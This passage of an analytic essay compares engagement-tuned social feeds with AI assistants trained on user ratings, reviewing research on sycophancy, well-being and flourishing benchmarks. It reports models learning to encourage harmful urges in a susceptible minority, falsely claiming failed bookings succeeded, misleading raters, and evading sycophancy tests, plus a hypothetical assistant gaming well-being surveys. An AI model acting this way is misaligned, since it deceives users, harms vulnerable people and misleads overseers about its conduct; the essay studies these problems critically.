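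| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of travelling |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
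| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward bad advice. Even when 2% did so, the model learned to recognize them from how they described themselves. It encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else sound advice.

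A hypothetical example shows how treating susceptible users differently can raise ratings. Suppose ordinary users rate sound advice at 0.8 and encouragement at 0.1, while susceptible users rate them at 0.2 and 0.9. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average rating is 0.788 when everyone gets sound advice, 0.116 when everyone gets encouragement, and 0.802 when each group gets the response it rates higher. The gain over sound advice for everyone is less than 2%, so a company watching the average rating would see a slight improvement. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find about two bad ones.

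The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in conventional safety training didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the resulting model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered people away from booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores matched the original model's.

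The experiment has clear limits. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. They also trained on user ratings alone, whereas OpenAI balanced ratings with other rewards. They argue that the problem can arise even if only a small minority of a company's users are like this. That is reasonable, but the experiment can't show how large the minority is or whether commercial training would produce a model that targets them. It does show that personalization can concentrate harm on the people least able to resist it while average ratings rise. Feeds could do the same, and Williams and colleagues note that recommender systems are trained similarly.

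### Meta's engagement-tuned characters

Meta has since published results from real users. Its apps let people create AI characters and chat with them for entertainment or company, and Nie and colleagues say they aimed to increase engagement. They measured both the breadth and the depth of engagement. Breadth was the average share of periods in a test week in which a person engaged at all, and depth was the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at least once.

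Meta built 15 versions of the underlying model and released eight to the public between the summer of 2024 and April 2025. Annotators chose the more engaging of two responses, and a reward model trained on their choices guided the tuning. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of the eight public versions increased engagement. One raised engagement breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%, and another raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

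The twelfth version failed as Goodhart's law would predict, because training had found responses that the reward model overrated. The reward model scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, the sort of data it had learned from, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta then optimized less hard, trying to keep such win rates below 65%, and the next versions raised engagement again.

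Nie and colleagues also studied thumbs-up ratings, and their findings support OpenAI's account. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they were saying thanks or good night, so a model trained to predict ratings learned to favour flattery. People rarely rated a clarifying question but did rate the final answer, so the predictions also favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. Meta decided not to use these predictions as a direct target for reinforcement learning, but did use them to help select training examples, together with a prediction of whether the user would reply within ten minutes. A response that persuades a lonely user to stop chatting and call a relative would fail by that second measure.

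The safeguards in this process keep a faulty reward model from hurting the engagement metric, but they don't protect users if engagement is a poor measure of their well-being. Meta tracked whether the characters followed instructions, refused reasonable requests, preached or overused emojis, and most of these measures improved. The report says that conversations on the product centre on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but its results include no measure of whether users felt better or worse. The tests also lasted a week, no longer than the tests that misled companies about clickbait.

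Other companies have a weaker version of the same incentive. Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued conversation even when a user would be better off with less. A flat subscription creates some incentive in the other direction, because each extra answer uses computing power but brings in no extra fee. A company that funded its assistant through advertising would have the same incentive as a feed company to prolong use.

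### Approval in real conversations

Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, provides evidence from ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude without reading them individually. They looked for three ways a conversation could leave someone less in charge of their own life. Suppose the woman on the train has quarrelled with her sister. The assistant might confirm her false suspicion that her sister is plotting against her, call the sister "toxic" before the woman has worked out what she thinks, or write a message that she sends word for word although it doesn't express what she wants to say.

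Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of distorting someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. If people had 100 million conversations with assistants a day, a rate of one in 2,000 would still mean 50,000 severe cases daily.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When there were signs that the harm had happened, ratings varied with the type of harm. People who regretted sending a message the assistant had written gave lower ratings than average, and some wrote things like "it wasn't me". People who had come to believe something false gave higher ratings than average,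 presumably because they didn't know it was false.

This casts more doubt on user ratings than most of the evidence from feeds does. Twitter users gave low ratings to the political posts that its algorithm picked, so their ratings revealed the problem. In these conversations, users' ratings don't reveal the harm unless they notice it before they rate the conversation. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

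The study can't show that people prefer such answers to better ones, because nobody saw an alternative. People in distress may be grateful for any attentive reply. The classifier also makes mistakes, and its labels mostly reflect the potential for harm, since a single conversation rarely shows what happened next. These risks became more common in rated conversations over the year to late 2025, rising sharply around June, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the assistant had changed or different people had started leaving ratings.

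### Trials with people

Experiments that assign people to different assistants can separate the effects of flattery from differences in who seeks it. Myra Cheng and colleagues, who had previously found that assistants endorse questionable accounts of a situation far more often than people do, published such experiments in *Science* in 2026. According to a summary by Anderson and colleagues, sycophantic models made people more dependent on the assistant and less inclined to act for others' benefit. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a 2026 review by Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, reports that people who got flattering advice about a conflict felt less responsible for it and were less willing to repair the relationship. The study measured intentions, and some people who don't intend to apologize later do. But the finding also concerns the other person in the conflict, whom no rating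 system consults.

Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily follow an assistant's personal advice but that their well-being doesn't improve. Similarly, redesigned feeds often raised satisfaction with the product without any sign of happier users. The finding about advice also counts against the strongest fears about assistants, since widespread harm from the advice should have lowered the well-being of the people who followed it.

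The evidence on loneliness is mixed. Denton and colleagues cite a 2025 randomized trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, which followed chatbot users over time, as evidence that prolonged use can contribute to loneliness and withdrawal. They also cite research by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions reduced loneliness. Both findings could be right if conversations bring short-term relief but later replace time with friends, or if companions help people who already have some friends and isolate those who don't. Denton and colleagues see signs of the second pattern.

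Researchers running trials of this kind can easily assign people to a type of chatbot, but participants usually decide how long to talk to it. If the heaviest users end up the loneliest, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have talked to it more. The deactivation experiments on Facebook avoided this problem.

A 2026 study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues reports that sycophantic AI makes dealing with people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. If others replicate this, it would be an example of a product changing what its users want, which theorists have feared feeds might do. A user who had come to find her friends tiring, for example, would truthfully say she preferred the assistant.

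### The reply that assistants mostly do tasks

A defender of assistants can answer that flattery and companionship are a small part of what assistants do. People use them to fix code, translate letters and look things up, and they can often check the results. If a program crashes, the user won't rate it highly, however charming the assistant is. Feeds have no comparable test of whether a video succeeded. Anderson and colleagues accept much of this. They write that training on preferences works well when people can judge success immediately, and they confine their criticism to personal advice and support. Nie and colleagues similarly note that developers of task-focused models can reward answers that a computer can verify, while developers of social chatbots can't. The low rates of severe risk in conversations with Claude, especially technical ones, also fit this reply.

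The reply is strong for tasks whose results users can see, but weaker when they can't, as in the simulated booking that never went through. Williams and colleagues also cite a study of real human raters, in which tuning on feedback led models to mislead the raters about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct. Raters who can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct will give both a thumbs-up.

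A correct answer can also harm the user in a way she won't notice when she rates it. A student who asks for a finished essay gets what she wanted and learns less. Denton and colleagues describe a year-long study of AI use among cancer specialists, which found that they became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise they needed to check the AI's work. Whether such a loss matters depends on the skill. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who navigate by GPS have lost little by forgetting how to steer by the stars.

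People's use of AI assistants is also shifting from tasks toward personal matters. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before, and that this use hadn't been a main focus of its work. An assistant tuned mostly on tasks will respond to a question about a marriage in the same way it responds to a task.

### The comparison with recommender systems

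Denton and colleagues compare the two histories directly. In their account, the move from clicks to "long-term value" mostly meant that companies measured behaviour for longer, without showing whether people were better off. They call the equivalent fault in assistants "alignment myopia", which means relying on what users prefer in the moment to judge what will benefit them over time. They warn that assistants could follow the same path if developers replace thumbs-up ratings with measures of continued use.

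The comparison fits Meta's characters best, since Meta tuned them for engagement from the start. It fits general assistants less well because their developers use many other signals, including written principles for how the model should behave. Reward models trained on careful comparisons can also limit flattery, as OpenAI says its main signal did before the update. Developers can test for sycophancy before a launch, for example by checking whether a model changes a correct answer when a user objects. A company that runs a feed has no equally simple test for whether a post was worth the user's time.

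Denton and colleagues are less convincing on the size of the problem. Their review sets short-term benefits of AI beside long-term risks to thinking, relationships, emotions and identity, but it doesn't estimate how common or how large any of the harms are. It cites some experiments, along with interviews, surveys and warnings about what might happen. They acknowledge that tuning isn't the only cause of these risks, and that long-term effects are hard to trace to particular model behaviours because so much else happens in people's lives, a difficulty Facebook's critics also faced.

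Assistants also lack the outside authors who made feeds worse, such as the publishers and political parties that wrote posts to suit Facebook's ranking. An assistant can flatter a user without them, and it does so in private. Other people don't see the flattery, but this also means no friend is there who might object.

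## What does the record predict for AI built to help people flourish?

Some researchers want companies to train assistants to improve people's lives as well as to avoid harming them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for AI that supports flourishing in ways its users choose for themselves. Anderson and colleagues propose, more narrowly, that each provider offer at least one optional mode that it trains and tests for long-term well-being.

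Anderson and colleagues describe three tensions that such a mode has to resolve. The first is when to measure success, since a reply that pleases someone tonight may look different in a month. The second is whose interests count. Advice to a woman about a quarrel with her sister, for example, also affects the sister. The third is how far the assistant should guide people who want to decide for themselves. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose the assistant's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them.

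A developer who agreed with all of this would still need a target for training the assistant. The candidates are people's approval in the moment, their stated values, their later behaviour and reports, and some outside standard of a good life. Given the experience with feeds, one way to test each candidate is to ask what would happen if software optimized hard for it.

### Approval in the moment

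AI companies already collect user feedback through thumbs-up ratings and comparisons between answers. This feedback works well for tasks, but in personal matters it can reward flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

Using expert judges might help, though perhaps not enough. In two studies reported in *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the top-voted advice on Reddit, a discussion site. GPT-4o also beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so experts can apparently notice that an adviser flatters people and still prefer it on other grounds. They may be right, since warmth has some value, but they judged only the text of the advice, not its effects on anyone who followed it.

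### Stated values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's declared values could replace engagement in ranking their X feeds. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values. Each value had a weight between −1 and 1. If someone sets "caring" to 1 and "wealth" to −0.5, a post that scores 5 on caring and 2 on wealth gets 5 − 1 = 4 points.

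Participants then saw the re-ranked feed beside X's own ranking, without labels, and tried to pick out the re-ranked one. In the first experiment, 141 people each saw a feed re-ranked by one value they held strongly, and they chose correctly 76.1% of the time. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves. They chose correctly 72.6% of the time if they had adjusted one value and 61.5% if they had adjusted more than one. Adjusting still more values didn't clearly make recognition worse.

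Random guessing would identify the right feed 50% of the time. Assuming people guessed at random whenever they couldn't tell the feeds apart, they actually recognized their own feed in about 45% of trials with one value and 23% with several. A person who asks for a mixture of values therefore can't easily check that she got it, and she might not notice if a company gradually let engagement back into the ranking.

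The experiments tested recognition, so they don't show whether people preferred the new feeds or felt better for reading them. The weights people chose correlated only 0.39 on average with their answers to a values questionnaire, which suggests that what people care about in life is a rough guide to what they want to read.

Strong optimization would add another problem. The language model scores what a post expresses, so authors who wanted an audience would learn to write posts that sound caring. An assistant trained this way might bring up family in every answer to a user who values family, without helping her see her own family more often.

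### Return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders*, tried to infer what users value on reflection from when they come back. The researchers, who work at Meta, assume that a useful visit keeps drawing people back for a long time, while the pull of a merely gripping one fades quickly. In their model, the rate at which a user visits is

visit rate = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

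The sum runs over her past visits, and s is the time since each one. μ is her basic rate of visiting. α₁ is the average number of further visits that a session's gripping content directly triggers, and α₂ is the average number that its usefulness directly triggers. β₁ and β₂ are the speeds at which these effects fade.

Suppose the impulsive pull decays at a rate β₁ of 4 per day and the useful pull at a rate β₂ of 1 per day. A day after a visit, the impulsive pull has fallen to about 2% of its original strength and the useful pull to 37%. A return after several days is therefore more likely to reflect usefulness, and with enough visits the software can identify which content produced which effect.

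The method worked on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. Ranking by inferred usefulness gave them the highest value possible in the simulation, while ranking by engagement gave them about half as much, even when gripping and useful content conflicted only slightly. But the method couldn't separate the two effects when they faded at the same speed.

Real users may well be closer to that last case, since the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggests that app habits can persist for weeks. Agarwal and colleagues don't model long-term addiction, but they warn that a company could increase its daily users by making sessions so gripping that people keep returning on impulse.

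Return visits are an even worse target for an assistant. If an assistant helps a tenant settle a dispute with her landlord, she may have no reason to come back, just as a good tutor's students eventually stop needing lessons.

### Regret and other delayed reports

A company could instead wait and ask people how things turned out. Anderson and colleagues recommend optional follow-ups after days or weeks, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale alongside questions about regret and progress towards goals.

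A trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute shows why it matters to wait before measuring well-being. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had people in a representative British sample of 2,302 talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Of these, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that 60% did so even for severe personal issues, and that the researchers asked about well-being straight after the conversation and again two weeks later. Yet *People readily follow personal advice from AI* found no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation. A company that counted how often users took the advice would have judged the chatbot a success. The trial tested only one conversation, however, and newer models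 may give better advice.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people through five daily conversations about relationships. It randomly assigned them to an assistant with no personal information, one that remembered earlier conversations, or one that had a summary of their survey answers. Its outcomes included whether people regretted what they had told the assistant. Personalization affected how people sought advice and shared information. But several changes over the five days, including how close people felt to the assistant, came mainly from repeated use, so a test of a single conversation would have missed them.

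Such trials are an affordable way to check a finished product. Participants' pay for the 4,960 conversations came to roughly $43,000 before bonuses, at $20 an hour and 26 minutes a session. Using them to train a model is harder, because a person may have dozens of conversations before she answers a question about how her month went, and most of what affects her answer happens outside those conversations.

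Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to connect replies to later outcomes, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The second is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. The third is to compare whole conversations by how they turned out. The first two methods reintroduce a proxy, with the same weaknesses as any other reward model.

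Regret can also be a misleading measure, because an assistant could reduce it by steering people away from every risk or by never letting them learn that its advice was wrong. Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that had left them believing something false, and they might not have regretted them a month later.

### Outside standards of a good life

A developer can judge the assistant against someone else's standard instead of relying on users' answers. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the technology company Gloo directed. It has 1,229 questions covering character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some have correct answers, while others describe a realistic situation and language models grade the response. None of the 28 models tested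 did well in every area, and the best scored 72 out of 100.

The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the seventh root, so good scores in some areas can't fully make up for a very bad score in another. A model with 80 in six areas and 5 in the seventh would get 54, while an ordinary average would give it 69.

The choice of areas therefore matters a lot. Hilliard and colleagues built on the work of Tyler VanderWeele at Harvard, who sees religious community as a path to flourishing but not as one of its main components. They added faith as a seventh area, citing research by Barna, an organization that studies faith and culture. With faith included, a hypothetical model that scored 80 in the other six areas and 30 in faith would drop from 80 to about 70 overall. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding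 of Human Flourishing* (2026) goes further and judges AI by the standard of one religion, which an atheist might reasonably not want her assistant to meet.

Other benchmarks concentrate on how assistants treat people:

- HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, covers 800 situations, such as a teenager worried about her body. It scores whether models respect users' attention, are honest and protect their longer-term well-being, according to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*.
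- ImpactBench uses 48,540 longer conversations between ten models and simulated adults and teenagers, with each behaviour marked as beneficial or harmful (MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?*).

All three benchmarks score what the assistant writes, not whether anyone's life improved. A developer who trained on them might get an assistant that mentions friendship and purpose even when the question is about tax. Laukkonen and colleagues make a similar criticism of single-question tests and suggest measuring whether people gain skills. For example, a student could take a test without her tutor, and the tutor's flattery wouldn't help her pass.

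### An assistant rewarded for life satisfaction

Suppose a company asks each user once a week, "How satisfied are you with your life, from 0 to 10?" and trains its assistant to raise the answers. The woman on the train answers 6 on average, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 1.

The assistant could help her make up with her sister, which might raise her average to 6.3. It could raise her recorded average more by choosing which day to ask. If it could tell which of the seven days was her best, her recorded answer would average about 7.35. If its guesses had a correlation of only 0.5 with her answers, she would still average about 6.7, a gain of 0.7 points with no change in her life. If answers differ between people with a standard deviation of 2, that gain would be about 0.34 SD, more than the average benefit of psychological interventions.

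The average can also rise because unhappy users leave. If 80 users answer 7 and 20 answer 3, the average is 6.2. If half the unhappy users quit, it rises to almost 6.6.

This could happen without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever tends to come before high answers. The table shows several ways it could happen and how a company could detect them.

| How the answers rise | What happens to the user | What would reveal it |
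|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks on good days | Nothing | An outside organization asks on random days |
| It recalls pleasant events just before asking | She feels better for a few minutes | An outside organization asks when she isn't using the app |
| Unhappy users leave | They lose the assistant and drop out of the average | Researchers follow everyone who started, including those who left |
| It persuades her to stop wanting a better job | She gives up a goal | Researchers record her goals at the start and compare her with people randomly given another assistant |
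| It tells her to cut off her sister | She has fewer quarrels, and her sister loses her | Researchers also ask the people close to her, with her consent |

The lost ambition is the hardest to judge. She may be wise to give up a job she was never going to get, or the assistant may have talked her out of something she would have loved. An outside survey would show that she is more satisfied in both cases. A hedonist might accept that result, but someone who gives weight to her original goals would want to know how she came to drop them.

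The outside survey also has to stay out of training, or the assistant will learn to raise its scores too. If the company's own survey rises by 0.7 points and the outside one by 0.1, most of the company's gain reflects higher scores rather than greater well-being. A company with millions of users could easily survey enough people to detect a gain of 0.1 points.

### Reasons the comparison with feeds may be wrong

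An assistant can ask people what they want instead of inferring it from when they stop scrolling, as a feed does. It can also explain why it disagrees and follow an instruction such as "don't let me send angry messages after ten at night". These abilities could solve much of the inference problem, because people wouldn't have to express what they want through clicks.

Assistants also learn from an enormous amount of writing, including a lot of sensible advice, as well as from records of behaviour. Financial advice is the best evidence that this helps. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which liquidity, or quick access to cash, came up in 83% of AI models' responses, although only 6% of users had mentioned it. A system that gave users only what they asked for would have covered it much less often. In simulations of people following the advice, most of those over 30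 built up meaningful savings, while around 40% of the people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000 saved.

The savings are simulated, and real people might not follow the advice for decades. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* also reports that AI struggles to adjust spending after a shock to someone's income. But the result shows that assistants trained with today's methods do more than tell people what they want to hear.

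Users might also pay for results. A language-tutoring company that earns a fee only when a student passes an exam has little reason to waste the student's time. It would have a reason to turn away weak students, so the contract would need to address that. Payment by results requires a result that both sides can verify, and few people would want their bill to depend on how satisfied they say they are with life.

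Taking instructions also has a drawback, because the company that builds a product on the model gives instructions too. When testers told 15 models to disregard human interests, 67% began behaving harmfully, according to ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*. The test dates from late 2025, and newer models may resist such instructions better.

### The charge of paternalism

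Critics object that any assistant trained for well-being will impose somebody's idea of a good life, while training on approval ratings at least leaves that judgment to the user. A company that decides people should want fewer arguments or more exercise could privately press that view on hundreds of millions of them.

Anderson and colleagues reply that people should choose the mode, see brief reasons when the assistant disagrees with them, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorizes the assistant to help her pursue her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition". They also point out that existing safety training contains value judgments that developers rarely acknowledge. A company can't avoid making such judgments by training on approval, since that is also a decision about what counts as a good answer.

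The reply works well against the fear of a nagging assistant that nobody asked for, but less well against the problem of hidden choices in training. A user can pick "coach" without knowing whether the developer measured success by happiness, achievement or faith. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can steer people, and they want companies to disclose what each mode optimizes and let auditors check it.

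Letting users switch the mode off also creates a difficulty. If the woman on the train can dismiss her coach at midnight, she can undo on impulse what she arranged after reflection. If she can't, the company is holding her to a decision she may have good reason to change. A fair compromise might be to let her cancel whenever she likes but delay the change until the next morning.

### Predictions

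The percentages below are rough judgments, and each depends on a company actually trying to build such an assistant.

If a large company announces that it is training a general assistant for long-term well-being, its main training signal will probably still be something software can count or predict within a conversation. The chance is about 85% unless an independent body checks outcomes. Facebook used points to measure meaningful interaction, and Pinterest used saves and downloads to measure long-term value. Assistant developers also have little evidence about people's lives that arrives quickly and in large amounts. This prediction would be wrong if the company published a training method based mainly on outcomes that outsiders measured weeks after the conversations.

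Users will probably like such an assistant more than they benefit from it. There is perhaps a 75% chance that, in a large randomized trial lasting several months, its average effect on general well-being would be less than 0.1 SD compared with an ordinary assistant. Changes to feeds have usually had even smaller effects, and the British advice trial found no lasting benefit. But an assistant can do more for someone than a reordered list of posts can, and psychological interventions show that larger gains are possible.

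There is about an 80% chance that scores on flourishing benchmarks will rise much faster than any measure of how well users' lives are going. Developers can train on the kinds of answers that graders like, and the benchmarks don't track users over time. Nobody has yet published a comparison of benchmark scores with users' later outcomes, so this prediction relies mostly on the general tendency of measures to become less reliable once people optimize for them.

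If people have to find the well-being mode in the settings, probably fewer than one in ten regular users will turn it on. Far fewer than that used feed controls or Instagram's break reminder. This prediction has only about a 70% chance of being right, because an assistant could offer the mode during a relevant conversation, and people who want a coach may look for one.

Any serious harm will probably (about 65% likely) fall on a small group and barely affect the average across users. A model trained on simulated users learned to give bad advice only to the few who rewarded it, but no one has shown a commercial assistant doing the same. To find out whether their assistants do this, companies would need to look separately at people in distress.

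The best early results should come from assistants with narrow aims that outsiders can check, such as helping people save money or pass an exam (perhaps a 75% chance). Staff at social media platforms found that narrow goals were easier to meet than general happiness, and a bank balance or an exam result is harder to raise with flattery than a survey answer. Even then, someone should check what people gave up to meet the goal, since a person can save money by no longer visiting her friends.
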